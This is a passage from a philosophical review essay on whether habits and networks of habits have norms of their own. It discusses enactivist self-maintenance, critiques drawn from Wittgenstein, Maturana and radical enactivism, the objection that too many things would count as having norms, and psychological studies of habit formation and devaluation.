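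Suppose a singer in a choir comes in two bars early. Nobody's health suffers, but the entry is wrong by the criteria of the choir, a pattern of joint activity that its members keep going by rehearsing and performing. The mistake matters to the singer, who is a living being. Similarly, the smoker's network of habits could supply criteria that the body does not, while the smoker remains the one to whom things matter. Mojica adds on a research poster that repeated interaction with others can give people needs unrelated to staying alive.

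Mojica's account fits the conflict cases well, because it allows sensorimotor norms to differ in content from metabolic norms without claiming that they exist independently. But it ties norms to life only if having a point of view requires life, an assumption that comes from the enactive definition it borrows. Someone who thinks a network of habits could have a point of view will want an argument for that assumption. Mojica also needs to explain why one system's criteria should matter to another. For example, a gang may sustain itself through its members' loyalty. A member who leaves does wrong by the gang's criteria, but may have good reason to ignore them.

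In *Varieties of normativity and mental health*, García and Barandiaran (2025) extend pluralism to social norms. They separate what constitutes a mental condition from its status, for instance as a disorder. In their view, relations between people help to constitute the condition, and people negotiate its status with one another. The state of someone's lungs or habits would then not settle whether they have a disorder.

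This approach suits a case that Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese find hard to classify. Someone drinks wine with bread and cheese, belongs to a tasting club and feels better for it, but may eventually become seriously ill. On García and Barandiaran's view, the drinker, the family and the doctors could all help decide how to classify this habit. A monist would also have to derive such social standards from survival, which looks harder than deriving a standard for a stride. But the existence of social standards doesn't show that habits have norms of their own, since a negotiated standard might be the only one that applies.

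### What would decide the matter

Psychologists could test for independent content in living people. They would need to disrupt habits without affecting health, as Kohler's goggles did, and show that people adjusted their behaviour to preserve their wider network of habits even when they gained no bodily benefit or reward. If the adjustments always followed signals such as hunger, pain and pleasure, the monist explanation would be simpler and fit the results just as well.

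A body can also outlive its habits. Doctors can keep a patient in a permanent vegetative state alive for years with a feeding tube. The patient's metabolism may be in good order, yet most people would say that something has gone terribly wrong. Pluralists can identify the problem as what Barandiaran calls mental death, the irreversible loss of organised behaviour. Monists can reply that a body which cannot feed itself also fails by a metabolic standard, but then a feeding tube should fix most of what is wrong, and it doesn't. The case is inconclusive because the patient has also lost consciousness, which may be what makes the condition so bad.

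To show that sensorimotor norms can exist without metabolic ones, pluralists need a case without metabolism. In 2008, Barandiaran and Moreno wrote that robots had no norms of their own because they lacked a biological body, but they also proposed building agents that would maintain an organisation at the level of behaviour. If engineers built a machine whose habits faded without use, depended on one another and guided its adjustments, pluralists would say that it had norms. Monists would disagree, and the machine's behaviour would not refute them, because they can accept that a machine could behave this way without having norms.

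But monists would have to say what the machine lacked. Pointing out that all the networks of habits we know of belong to living bodies would not be enough, because that might be an accident of history. If the machine's problem is that it doesn't produce its own material, engineers could in principle give it a workshop for making spare parts, and it is unclear why this should make its habits matter. If the difference is that living things need a constant flow of energy to exist, engineers could store the machine's habits in a memory that loses its contents when the power fails. And if monists say only that nothing matters to the machine, they are repeating their conclusion.

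The machine could also be a problem for pluralists. If it met the condition that they think gives a cell its norms, but still seemed to have nothing at stake, they would have to find another difference between the machine and the cell, or question whether the condition is enough to give the cell norms.

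## The view that self-maintenance yields no norms

Some philosophers doubt that self-maintenance gives norms even to a cell. If they are right, monists and pluralists share a mistake, and habits cannot get norms in the way cells were supposed to. Some of these critics think norms need a community, and others think purposes exist only in an observer's description. Radical enactivists explain what a mind is directed at by its history, not by how it currently maintains itself.

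### Seeming right and being right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has practised addition with numbers below 1,000. When the teacher asks for 1,000 + 2, he answers 1,004. He insists that he is going on as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on". His earlier sums fit that rule as well as they fit ordinary addition. If following a rule meant only acting in line with one's own interpretation of it, he could never be wrong, because some interpretation fits any answer. Whatever seemed right to him would count as right, so there would be no standard of correctness for his answers to meet.

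Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, apply this argument to sense-making, the enactivist term for how an organism picks out what is significant in its surroundings. Enactivists count a bacterium's response to sugar as good because it keeps the bacterium alive. The critics argue that, by that test, the pupil's answer would also be good as long as it didn't upset his stability.

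People who hold this view accept that someone can follow a norm when nobody else is there to check. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently, and a woman who keeps dripping milk from a carton can learn to hold it the other way round. But other people could share these practices, and Crusoe and the woman learned from a community that what seems right may be wrong. A bacterium has had no such training, so on this view it cannot follow a norm.

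Two years earlier, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, the same three philosophers had argued that dispositions are enough to describe the bacterium. Sugar, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even if nobody ever puts it there. Their main example is Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. He stops after his doctor warns him about lung disease, although the urge remains. A norm from outside has restrained his disposition. No such norm restrains a cell's dispositions, so the philosophers deny that its behaviour can be correct or incorrect, though they grant that it can succeed or fail.

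However, Manolo's case doesn't show that the norm is social. He stops because smoking threatens his lungs, and he would have had the same reason if he had discovered the danger himself. The comparison with the pupil is also weak, since enactivists accept that some norms are social and don't offer self-maintenance as a standard for arithmetic. But they need to explain how an organism on its own could get something wrong.

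### Establishing a norm and following it

Barandiaran and Egbert offer such an explanation, using the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's distinction between establishing a norm and following it. In their simulated cell, the metabolism establishes the norm by determining how much more food the cell needs in each state. The cell's swimming follows the norm if it changes the food supply in the direction needed. Different equations govern the metabolism and the swimming, so the swimming can fail to follow the norm.

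The model even contains a crude counterpart to the gap between seeming right and being right. Whether the cell swims on or turns depends on

U = [F]ₜ − [F]ₜ₋₀.₀₁ + q

where the first two terms give the recent change in food and q is a random sensing error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The cell swims on if U is zero or more. If food has fallen by 0.005 but q happens to be 0.008, U is 0.003, and the cell swims on as if food were increasing.

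Heras-Escribano and colleagues also claim that nobody could distinguish a failure in the cell's behaviour from one due to a hostile environment. The model allows this distinction too. In what Barandiaran and Egbert call the futile region, the cell will die whatever it does, because there is too little food within reach or it cannot swim fast enough. A cell there can swim in the right direction until it dies, in which case its death is due to the environment and not to a failure in its behaviour.

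This allows for error, but the critics also require that an agent be able to realise it has erred. The simulated cell cannot, because its metabolism has no effect on how it swims. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making the swimming depend on the metabolism as well as on food, and they cite experiments showing that many species of bacteria swim this way. That would connect the cell's behaviour to its condition, but it still wouldn't make the cell aware of a mistake.

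The awareness requirement is demanding. Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that it excludes a two-year-old who swears without knowing better. It would probably also mean that an infant who looks for a toy in the wrong place breaks no norm of her own.

One of the three, de Pinedo García, now describes their earlier criticism of norms for bacteria as misplaced (*Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, 2020). Wittgenstein ruled out rules that only one agent could ever follow. De Pinedo García argues that it is enough for a rule that a similarly placed agent could act in a similar way to advance its goals. But he still denies that biologists discover norms by describing organisms. He thinks that recognising something as an agent already means evaluating what it does and what would be better or worse for it.

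### Whether the distinction applies to habits

The model covers only metabolism, and habits raise a further difficulty. Swimming doesn't change the chemistry that sets the cell's needs, but acting on a habit changes the habit. If the pupil keeps adding 4, adding 4 becomes his habit, and his next wrong answer fits that habit. A lone habit therefore comes close to the situation Wittgenstein described, in which doing something is enough to make it right.

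The toy equation for a self-sustaining habit shows how a mismatch is still possible. In that equation, a habit fades if its strength falls below 0.5. At a strength of 0.4, it changes at the rate

2.5(0.4)²/(1 + 0.4²) − 0.4 ≈ −0.055

so extra practice at a steady rate of just over 0.055 would restore it, and anything less would not. At a strength of 0.2, the extra practice needed is about 0.105. These figures are a simple counterpart to the cell's normative field, and what a person actually does can fall short of them. A pianist may think that playing a piece once a month will keep it in her fingers, and be wrong.

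However, the extra practice has to come from something other than the habit, because the equation already includes the practice the habit produces. In a network, it could come from other habits that rely on this one. The distinction therefore applies more naturally to networks, where the dependence among habits sets the norm and particular acts either follow it or don't.

Networks also change, so a critic might reply that the standard will always move to fit the behaviour, but this takes time. The walker's new way of placing his feet may have become part of his network of habits by the end of the week, but it wasn't on the first morning, when he stumbled. Barandiaran and Egbert make a similar point about animals that gradually develop a tolerance to a poison. A dose they survive later would have killed them at the start, so their limit was real even though it moved.

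### Purposes that belong to the observer

In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward defend part of Humberto Maturana's position against the enactivists who built on it. Maturana held that the structure of any physical system determines how it changes. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the machine's structure determines how it plays. Cells also respond to triggers from their surroundings in ways that their own structure determines, so this doesn't set them apart from other physical systems. On this view, living things are mechanisms like any others, and the purposes we attribute to them belong to our descriptions.

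Enactivists often argue that organisms are directed at the world because sensing and moving form a closed loop. Villalobos and Ward reply that a closed loop, unlike an arrow, has no beginning or direction, and no part of it is more of a target than any other. They suggest that we see the activity as pointing towards the environment because we observe it from there.

Thompson adds that an organism interacts with only some features of its surroundings, so sugar becomes food for a bacterium. But a candle flame depends on oxygen and not argon, and nobody thinks it values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward conclude that neither a closed loop nor selective interaction is enough to give a system a purpose, and they ask why the two together should be enough. They claim only that enactivists haven't justified going beyond Maturana, not that they have proved him right.

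The comparison with a circle is a good objection to deriving purposes from closure alone. But enactivists also appeal to viability, and a loop with no beginning can still strengthen or run down. The flame is a harder case, because it can run down too. One possible answer is the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction, which *Life as Plasmas* (2026) explains with the same example. A flame sustains itself but cannot change its behavior to find better conditions, whereas a bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling. The difference is real, but a follower of Maturana could describe the switching as one more mechanism.

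Barandiaran replies that Maturana couldn't avoid using norms himself. Maturana wrote that the role of an organism's effector surfaces, such as its muscles, is to "maintain constant" the states of its sensory surfaces. But a part can fail to perform its role, and maintaining something means correcting deviations, which can also fail. If Maturana had meant only that muscles do keep sensory states constant, he would have been wrong, because they often don't.

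This is an effective criticism of Maturana's wording, but it doesn't refute his position. He could have said that muscular activity usually reduces changes in sensory states, and then listed the exceptions without calling them failures. Besides, we say that a thermostat maintains a temperature, although its owner decides what temperature it should maintain. Barandiaran and Rama deny that a state is a system's goal just because the system returns to it, so a tendency to correct deviations can't establish a norm on their view either.

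Gambarotto and Mossio defend purposive language in another way. They argue that talk of natural selection cannot replace talk of purpose, because selection can occur only if there are already purposive organisms struggling to exist. Followers of Maturana would probably reply that "struggling" is again the observer's description, and that selection requires only that some organisms leave more offspring than others.

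### Directedness without conditions of satisfaction

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), object instead to talk of meaning and value in simple organisms. Like other enactivists, they reject the idea that basic minds work by representing the world, and they think such talk brings representation back. In their view, anything with specified conditions of satisfaction has content, the feature of a representation that makes it accurate or inaccurate. Since they hold that basic minds lack content, they conclude that a mind can be directed at something without any such conditions.

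They explain this directedness by history. An animal responds to certain things because it and its ancestors have interacted with them in the past. On this view, evolution can give a response its target, but the organism's current self-maintenance doesn't specify what would satisfy the response.

Barandiaran takes the opposite view, that being directed at something requires conditions of satisfaction. He argues that an organism doesn't have to represent these conditions, because they can come from what its network of habits needs to keep going. He adds that history by itself cannot explain behaviour, since the past affects what an animal does now only through the traces it has left in the animal or its surroundings.

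He is right about what causes behaviour, but Hutto and Myin could agree and still hold that history determines what the behaviour is directed at. The two views differ on the simulated robot that Egbert and Barandiaran supplied with 5,000 random nodes, which had no past behaviour when it first moved. Its first movements were directed at nothing if directedness comes from history, but they might already have had conditions to meet if it comes from present organisation. Few people would credit the robot with aims, but that may be because it is so simple and not because it lacks a past.

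Barandiaran's main claim is more plausible. If an infant is reaching for a toy, getting it must differ in some way from closing her hand on air. But self-maintenance doesn't seem to supply the right condition, because only getting the toy would satisfy the reach, while her network of habits will almost certainly survive whether she gets it or not.

### From "the habit ends unless p" to "p ought to be so"

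The three groups of critics could all agree that a habit will end unless some condition p is met, such as weekly practice, without having to accept that p ought to be met. Heras-Escribano and colleagues could accept a map of such conditions, like the cell's normative field, as a detailed account of dispositions. Villalobos and Ward could accept it as a description of a mechanism, and Hutto and Myin as a result of the habit's history.

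De Pinedo García recalls an argument that G. E. Moore made in 1903. Even if we know that something is pleasant, we can sensibly ask whether it is good, so "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". In the same way, a smoker can know that another cigarette would help keep the habit going and still ask whether that would be good.

Moore's argument shows a difference in meaning, but persistence might still be what makes something good for a habit. De Pinedo García points out that saying a frog's surroundings are good for it is different from saying they contain a certain protein, even if the protein is what makes them good. An enactivist could say something similar about persistence, but would need a reason beyond the fact that the habit would otherwise end.

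Barandiaran and Egbert argue that self-maintenance yields norms because, as Kant held, norms come from what makes a thing possible. In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch objected to a similar attempt to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent. He argued that someone can accept that agents must meet certain conditions and still ask why they should be an agent. It is even easier to ask why a habit should continue.

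Whether a habit's need for p implies that p ought to happen depends on what "ought" means. If it means that someone has a reason to bring p about, the inference fails, because a nail-biter has no reason to keep biting just because the habit would otherwise fade. If it means only that the habit needs p to continue, the inference holds trivially, but then a flame ought to have oxygen in the same sense.

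An enactivist needs a meaning between these two. The best candidate is that p ought to be so when a self-sustaining organisation needs p in order to continue, and regulates its own activity in ways that tend to bring p about but can fail. Similarly, saying that a weak heart ought to pump harder assesses the heart without telling anyone what to do. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) gives a similarly modest definition of norms, as viability constraints whose violation triggers reorganisation.

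With this meaning, the step holds by definition, and whether habits regulate themselves in the required way becomes an empirical question. But the definition doesn't support everything enactivists want to say. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, infers from an agent's need to maintain itself that things matter to it, which requires a further argument. Barrett asks whether the value of mere persistence could account for creativity and enjoyment, and *Irruption Theory* raises a similar doubt about concern for others. This "ought" also doesn't give anyone a reason to act, since a smoker who skips a cigarette after dinner may fail by the habit's standard and have nothing to regret.

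## The objection that too many things would count as having norms

A candle flame sustains itself. Its heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. If self-maintenance is a source of norms, a flame seems to have them, and so do many other things that few people would credit with standards of their own. Critics can put the objection as a short argument:

1. If everything self-sustaining and precarious has norms, then flames, convection cells, footpaths, tics, catchy tunes and bureaucratic routines have norms.
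2. These things do not have norms.
3. Therefore, being self-sustaining and precarious is not enough for having norms.

Convection cells form in a shallow pan of oil over low heat. Warm oil rises in the middle of each cell, cools at the surface and sinks at the edges, drawing up more warm oil. A footpath attracts the walkers who keep it clear. A boy with a sniffing tic may feel a moment's relief that makes him more likely to sniff again, and a tune may come back more readily the more often somebody hums it. In a bureaucratic routine, a department might collect a monthly form from every branch of a company. The number of forms justifies the department's budget, which pays the clerks who send out the forms and chase the late ones.

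Defenders could dispute some of these cases. For instance, if people would cross the lawn even without the path, their walking does not depend on it, so the two do not form a closed loop. But critics need only one good case, and the flame is hard to dismiss. *Living systems* observes that we don't say a flame uses up wax in order to stay in existence.

### The same dispute about functions

Philosophers of biology have already had this argument about functions. On the organisational theory, a part's function is what it does to maintain a system and so, indirectly, itself, as the heart does by pumping blood. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that this theory counts too many effects as functions. He begins with an example that Christopher Boorse used in 1976 against an earlier theory. A hose in a laboratory leaks a gas that knocks out anyone who tries to seal it.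 The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out is not its function.

Organisational theorists have added conditions to exclude such cases. Gerhard Schlosser required that a system be able to keep itself going by different means in different circumstances, which the leaking hose cannot do. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) required different parts to make different contributions, which excludes flames and hurricanes.

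Garson replies that panic disorder satisfies both conditions. Someone feels lightheaded in a yoga posture, takes this for the start of a heart attack, and panics. Afterwards, they watch their body more closely and so notice more odd sensations. They also avoid the posture, so they never learn that it is harmless. The disorder sustains itself in more than one way, and the vigilance, the false beliefs and the attacks each contribute something different. Yet clinicians regard panic attacks as dysfunctional, and nobody thinks that their function is to make people vigilant.

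This example is more awkward for pluralists about autonomy than the flame is, because vigilance and avoidance are habits, or very like them. Pluralists could reply that the parts of a virus have functions even though the virus harms its host. Garson considers this reply and accepts a version of it for tumours. Cancer cells vary and undergo selection, so a tumour can develop resistance to treatment, but he knows of nothing comparable in panic disorder. But pluralists don't think norms require selection, and they already hold that smoking has a norm that conflicts with the smoker's health. They could say the same of panic disorder, though they would then have to accept one more case that critics find absurd.

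### Four filters

Pluralists have their own conditions for having norms, and these can be used to rule cases out. The table shows how four of these conditions apply to the six cases and how each condition relates to the original theory.

| | Network of different patterns | Active compensation for disturbance | Regulation for the sake of the whole | Distinct from its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
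| Flame | No | No, only passive recovery | No | Doubtful |
| Convection cells | No, all alike | No, only passive recovery | No | Doubtful |
| Footpath | No | No, the walkers do it | No | No |
| Tic | No | Perhaps | No | No, part of a person |
| Catchy tune | No | No, only passive recovery | No | No, part of a person |
| Bureaucratic routine | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, through its staff | Perhaps |
| Does the filter follow from the theory? | Only in part | No, but there is a separate reason for it | Only from the account of agency | Yes, but then it excludes little |

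Requiring a network of habits would exclude every case except the routine. Barandiaran and Rama liken a single habit to a parasite to explain why it falls short. But a tapeworm is a living thing that can do well or badly while it harms its host, so if a tic were like a tapeworm, it would have norms. The comparison shows at most that a habit's norms are not the person's. Barandiaran and Rama also grant a single habit a basic sort of normativity and reserve the proper sort for a network, so their requirement ranks the cases without excluding any.

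The theory doesn't fully justify this filter either. A single habit already includes two processes that depend on each other, the behaviour and the mechanisms behind it. A lone habit's standard is crude, which is a good reason to want the filter, but that doesn't show that self-maintenance produces norms only in networks of habits.

Panic disorder also passes the test, unless the network has to be the whole of a person's behaviour. Garson discusses a similar restriction, which limits functions to what helps the whole organism. He objects that it abandons the generality of the organisational theory, whose defenders also find functions in ecosystems. Pluralists would face a similar difficulty. Barandiaran and Rama allow that one person can have several "regional identities", such as the teacher at work and the parent at home. If these can have norms, it is hard to see why the panic system can't.

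Compensation has to be active, meaning that the system changes what it does in a way that counteracts the disturbance. Otherwise the requirement would include a flame that straightens after a draught bends it, and convection cells that form again after someone stirs the oil. An experiment described in *The Challenge of Normativity* is a problem even for this stricter requirement. Researchers put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and applied 26,000 volts. The beads joined into branching structures, which repaired themselves when damaged, moved towards sources of energy and changed shape to get round obstacles. That looks like active compensation, but few people would say that things can go badly for the beads.

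A self-sustaining system might survive without compensating for anything, only because nothing has disturbed it. In 2005, Di Paolo therefore added a further condition to the enactive account of life, which he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish tendencies that take it towards the limits of its viability from those that don't, and can act to reverse the dangerous ones. Di Paolo was trying to explain how an organism can be doing well or badly when being alive is all or nothing, so he didn't add the condition to exclude flames.

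The next filter requires regulation. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, grounds biological purposiveness in regulatory control, and Barandiaran likewise requires regulation that preserves the network of habits. Saying that regulation happens "for the sake of the whole" already describes a purpose, so a theory meant to explain purposes must restate the phrase in causal terms. It could mean that the state of the whole affects some mechanism, whose response tends to keep the whole going. This would exclude flames, which have no such mechanism, and tics and tunes, which serve no larger whole of their own.

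But the department that collects forms may have one. When fewer forms arrive, the manager sees that the budget is at risk and makes the form shorter. Defenders can say this is the manager's purpose, not the routine's. But a network of habits also works through parts with needs of their own, since neurons are living cells. Aguilera (2016), in *Dinámicas de Interacción y Autonomía en Sistemas Cognitivos*, reports experimental evidence that coordinated activity among people can sometimes produce a collective autonomous agent. If defenders accept this evidence, they can't exclude the department merely because it consists of people.

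This filter might also exclude the cases it was meant to keep. Nobody has shown that a person's habits include a mechanism that responds to the state of the whole network. Without one, the walker's network of habits would fail the test, as the flame does, and his stride would have no norm on that first morning in stiff shoes.

Finally, defenders can require an individual that is distinct from its surroundings. In the enactive definition, processes form a distinct unit by depending on one another, so this requirement adds nothing to closure, and a flame may well meet it. Requiring a barrier like a cell's membrane would exclude the flame, but it would also exclude networks of habits, which have no such barrier and can include tools and paths. Defenders could instead require a full agent that actively modulates its exchanges with the world. But according to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, a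 kitten warmed by its mother is subject to a norm without being an agent in that exchange, so on their account having a norm does not require agency.

### Steering by better and worse

*The Challenge of Normativity* (*Adaptive Behavior*, 2025) sets a stricter condition than any of these filters. It counts behaviour as norm-guided only if differences between better and worse steer it now. People can feel when a room is too hot, for example, but can't sense high levels of radiation. The radiation is still bad for them, so a norm applies to them but can't guide what they do.

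The paper takes felt preferences as its model. Someone may shift in a chair because of a vague discomfort, before knowing what is wrong or what would help. The discomfort doesn't specify a goal, but the person can feel which positions are slightly better or worse and moves towards the better ones. The problem is to explain how a simple organism could do something similar without consciousness or representations.

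The paper answers that a system can follow a proxy, a variable that it can respond to and that usually rises as the system's prospects improve. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the cell's proxy is food. The branching structures in the oil also seem to follow one, since they tend towards states that produce entropy faster, and these states happen to preserve them. The paper sets two conditions for genuine norm-following. Following the proxy must approximate what the system needs to last, and the variables that direct this must belong to the system's own organisation. In the experiment with the beads, the branches affect how charge is distributed on the oil, but the researchers set the voltage and chose the container. The paper leaves open whether the structures direct themselves.

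The biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a model that does better on the second condition. His "autogen" consists of two chemical processes. The first produces molecules, and in the second these assemble into a shell, which keeps together the catalysts that the first process needs. If the shell breaks, the two processes can rebuild it. But the autogen seems able only to hold itself together, whereas organisms also adjust in many small ways when they are in no danger. According to the paper, the autogen may therefore not be responsive enough.

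Habits especially need a proxy because they last for months or years, while a single step takes about half a second. The walker can't feel during one step whether his habits will still hold together next year, but he can feel that the step is unfamiliar and adjust the next one. Past practice determines what feels familiar, so this proxy would belong to his own network of habits. If movements that feel familiar also tend to preserve the network, the walker meets both conditions. But if his surroundings change permanently, his old way of walking may feel right long after it has stopped working.

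Among the simulated habits, the iterant deformable sensorimotor medium of Egbert and Barandiaran does respond to one relevant difference. Suppose that the robot's motor state lies midway between two nodes, 0.03 from each, and that both nodes record movement at right angles to the line between them. One node is fresh, with an influence factor of 1, and the other has gone unvisited for 1,000 time units, so its factor is 0.15. The attraction term then pulls the motors towards the fresh node at a rate of

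0.03 × (1 − 0.15)/(1 + 0.15) ≈ 0.022

The difference in strength between the two nodes now steers the robot, as the paper requires. But it steers the robot towards the stronger habit regardless of what the network needs, so the weaker one declines further even if the rest of the network depends on it.

Woolford and Egbert's linked controller comes closer to meeting the requirement, because it favours actions that let the next one succeed. But its links can't break, so the record of successes and failures can't be a proxy for the network's survival. No habit model described so far fully meets the requirement. A modeller might meet it by letting links fade and making the robot favour movements that strengthen the weakest link the others rely on.

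The other filters are still needed alongside this requirement. Many people with tics feel an urge that grows until they give in to it, and then feel relief. They are responding to a difference between worse and better, and by doing so they may keep the tic going. If a tic counted as an autonomous individual, there would be a good case that it meets both conditions. Barandiaran and Rama's requirements for goal-directed behaviour might exclude it, since the two writers class repeatedly checking a locked door, with nothing new to learn, as blind repetition. But a tic that stops once the urge has gone isn't blind in the same way.

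### Acting against self-maintenance

Self-maintenance may also be too narrow a standard. Chanet and Eubelen, in *Towards autonomous artificial agents* (2019), use four real-life cases to argue that autonomous action can violate both the maintenance of behaviour and the closure of an organisation. One case is the mother octopus, which sacrifices herself for her eggs. In 2014, biologists reported that a deep-sea octopus had guarded her eggs for 53 months, the longest brooding period then known in any animal. If what is good for the octopus is whatever keeps her or her habits going, this behaviour seems to be a mistake.

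An obvious reply is that her genes drive her to do it. Chanet and Eubelen answer that the norm would then come from the history of her species and not from her own organisation. Defenders could also treat the lineage as the system that maintains itself. According to Garson, some organisational theorists do this to explain the bee's sting, which has a function although it doesn't preserve itself. But if lineages, ecosystems and habits can all be self-maintaining systems, it becomes harder to exclude tunes and routines, so answering the charge of narrowness this way strengthens the charge of breadth.

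Chanet and Eubelen also challenge Di Paolo's remark that habits, as self-sustaining structures, are never bad for themselves. They ask about disgust and boredom with one's own behaviour. Suppose that a woman listens to the same album on her way to work every morning until she can't bear it. Nothing has stopped her from listening and her health is fine, but the repetition that was supposed to strengthen the habit has ended it.

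A pluralist could say that too much repetition lies outside the habit's limits, or that boredom helps the network by keeping it varied. Both are possible, and Chanet and Eubelen themselves suggest that a robot's preferences might seem more its own if a stable environment gradually became boring to it. But if boredom and keeping to a habit can both count as serving the network, the theory will fit any behavior unless it has an independent measure of what the network needs.

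Disgust raises a different problem, because it is directed at the habit itself. A man who is disgusted by his nail-biting is judging it by a standard other than the habit's own, which could come from the rest of his habits, from his health or from what other people think. The network view can explain his disgust if the biting interferes with his other habits. If it doesn't, and he would still be glad to stop, the standard probably has another source.

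A person who deliberately gives up a habit succeeds only when the habit is gone. Pluralists can explain why someone would give up one habit to protect the others. They can even explain why a lawyer would leave her career, friends and hobbies to enter a monastery, since Barandiaran's maxim is to preserve one's capacity to behave, and she will acquire new habits there. But that explanation doesn't cover a hunger striker who is prepared to die.

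The octopus and the hunger striker count against the view that every norm comes from self-maintenance, but not against the view that self-maintenance is one source of norms among others. A pluralist can say that the striker follows a political norm at the expense of sensorimotor and metabolic ones. Barandiaran and Rama would find it harder to give that reply, because they put the self-maintenance of the whole sensorimotor organisation at the top of an agent's goals. Barrett similarly asks whether innovation and growth can be more than accidents under a norm of persistence. *The Challenge of Normativity* notes that some enactivists have responded by looking for norms of transformation, but have yet to define them.

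### Whether norms come in degrees

Pluralists could also deny the second premise and accept that flames have very simple norms. The philosopher of biology Lenny Moss asks whether norms begin with the living cell or whether a thorough naturalist should look for their origins throughout non-living nature. On the second option, there would be no sharp line between things that have norms and things that don't. A flame would have a trace of normativity, a single habit a little more, and a person's network of habits a great deal.

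*Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* offers some support for a tolerant attitude. It argues that Garson's objection treats closure as a definition, when it is better understood as a model built for generality. A general model may fit things its builders weren't thinking of, as the mathematics of waves fits both water and sound. Pluralists could study flames and habits with the same model. But things that fit the same model can still differ in other ways, so the fit doesn't show that a flame has norms.

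Saying that norms come in degrees also doesn't settle which things have any. Wealth comes in degrees, but a stone has none. Pluralists would have to say what the degrees measure, and the obvious measures can rank the same things differently. The structures in the oil compensate for many disturbances but have few distinct parts. The department has many distinct parts and may respond to trouble more intelligently than some animals, but it seems odd to conclude that more is at stake for the department than for a snail.

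If "norm" means only a condition that something must meet to continue, it does no harm that many things have norms, but the claim that habits have them is then hardly worth defending. If having norms also requires a system to regulate itself, a flame has none, and only self-regulating systems can have them to different degrees. This stricter definition doesn't rule out a department, and it includes a person's habits only if they depend on one another and respond when one of them is threatened.

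## What psychology finds about how habits persist and decay

Experiments can test three steps in the argument for sensorimotor norms. If habits sustain themselves by being enacted, using a habit should strengthen it. If habits are precarious, leaving one unused should weaken it. And if a person's habits form a network in which they depend on one another, disturbing one habit should disturb those linked to it.

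An associationist could accept the first two predictions. Egbert and Barandiaran themselves suggest that Thorndike's Law of Exercise was the first scientific statement that habits reinforce themselves through repetition. Evidence for these predictions would therefore support the enactive account without favouring it over associationism. But if either prediction failed, the enactive argument would lose a premise.

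### How practice strengthens a habit

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduates, to choose a healthy act and perform it every day for 12 weeks in the same situation. One might eat fruit with lunch, for example, or run for 15 minutes before dinner. Each day the volunteers rated how automatic the act felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. Lally and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

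y = a − be^(−cx)

Here y is automaticity on day x, a is the plateau it approaches, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c sets how fast automaticity rises. Each day of practice adds less than the day before, and eventually almost nothing. With the reported median values (a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042), a person starts at 5 and gains about 1.2 points on the first day but only 0.1 on the sixty-first.

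Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, the curve fitted 39 well. Those 39 took a median of 66 days to reach 95 per cent of their plateau, and the range was 18 to 254 days. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study lasted only 84 days. Many of the people the curve did not fit had practised less regularly.

Missing one day made little difference. On 140 occasions, someone missed a day after performing the act three days in a row, and automaticity fell by an average of 0.29 points. When people resumed the next day, their scores were 0.55 points higher than before the gap, compared with a rise of 0.79 over a similar period without a missed day. Longer gaps may matter more. Lally and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Christopher Armitage in which people who missed a week of exercise were less likely to exercise later.

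The famous figure of 66 days to form a habit rests on only 39 people, as de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues point out in *The Shape of Habits*. They designed a replication at four European universities, with a target of 800 participants. The review *Time to form a habit* covers 20 studies with 2,601 participants and rates 11 of them as having a high risk of bias. Only four studies reported how long habits took to form. Their medians ranged from 59 to 66 days and their means from 106 to 154, while individuals took from 4 to 335 days. Repeated attempts do not always produce a habit. Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Habit*, reanalysed monthly surveys of 254 people over six months and found two typical courses, one in which a habit formed and one in which it weakened.

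All these studies of automaticity rely on self-reports. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) instead uses records of gym visits by more than 30,000 people and of hand washing by more than 3,000 hospital workers. It treats a habit as formed when the behaviour is about as predictable from its context as it will ever be. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, this took about six months on average for going to the gym and a few weeks for hand washing. But hospital workers have many chances to wash their hands in a single shift, so the two habits may differ less in the number of repetitions they need than in the number of days.

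The evidence supports the claim that practice strengthens habits, but a self-sustaining habit must also cause its own practice. Lally's volunteers found the act more automatic as they practised it, but they had agreed to perform it every day, so their scores don't show that automaticity made them practise.

Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) report in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, the supplement to the machine-learning study, that 76 per cent of gymgoers were less likely to visit the longer they had stayed away. They also found that 82 per cent were more likely to visit if they had gone more often in the past week. We would expect both patterns if each visit helped to cause the next. But an injury or a busy month can also keep someone away for weeks, and then the earlier absences predict the later ones without causing them. Buyalskaya and colleagues warn that their method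 finds useful predictors, which need not cause the behaviour.

### What the devaluation test measures

Many neuroscientists test for habit differently, by checking whether an act continues once its result is no longer wanted. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then devalue the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating, and return the rat to the lever. A rat that presses less is taking the food's present value into account, but if it presses as much as before, the experimenters conclude that the pressing has become a habit. In 1982, Christopher Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back, but rats trained with 500 did not.

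The test reflects the usual definition of habit in psychology. *Correcting Ryle's Mistake* (Huffermann, 2024) quotes a version by Wendy Wood and Dennis Rünger, in which habits are learned automatic responses activated by recurring cues and unaffected by short-term changes in goals.

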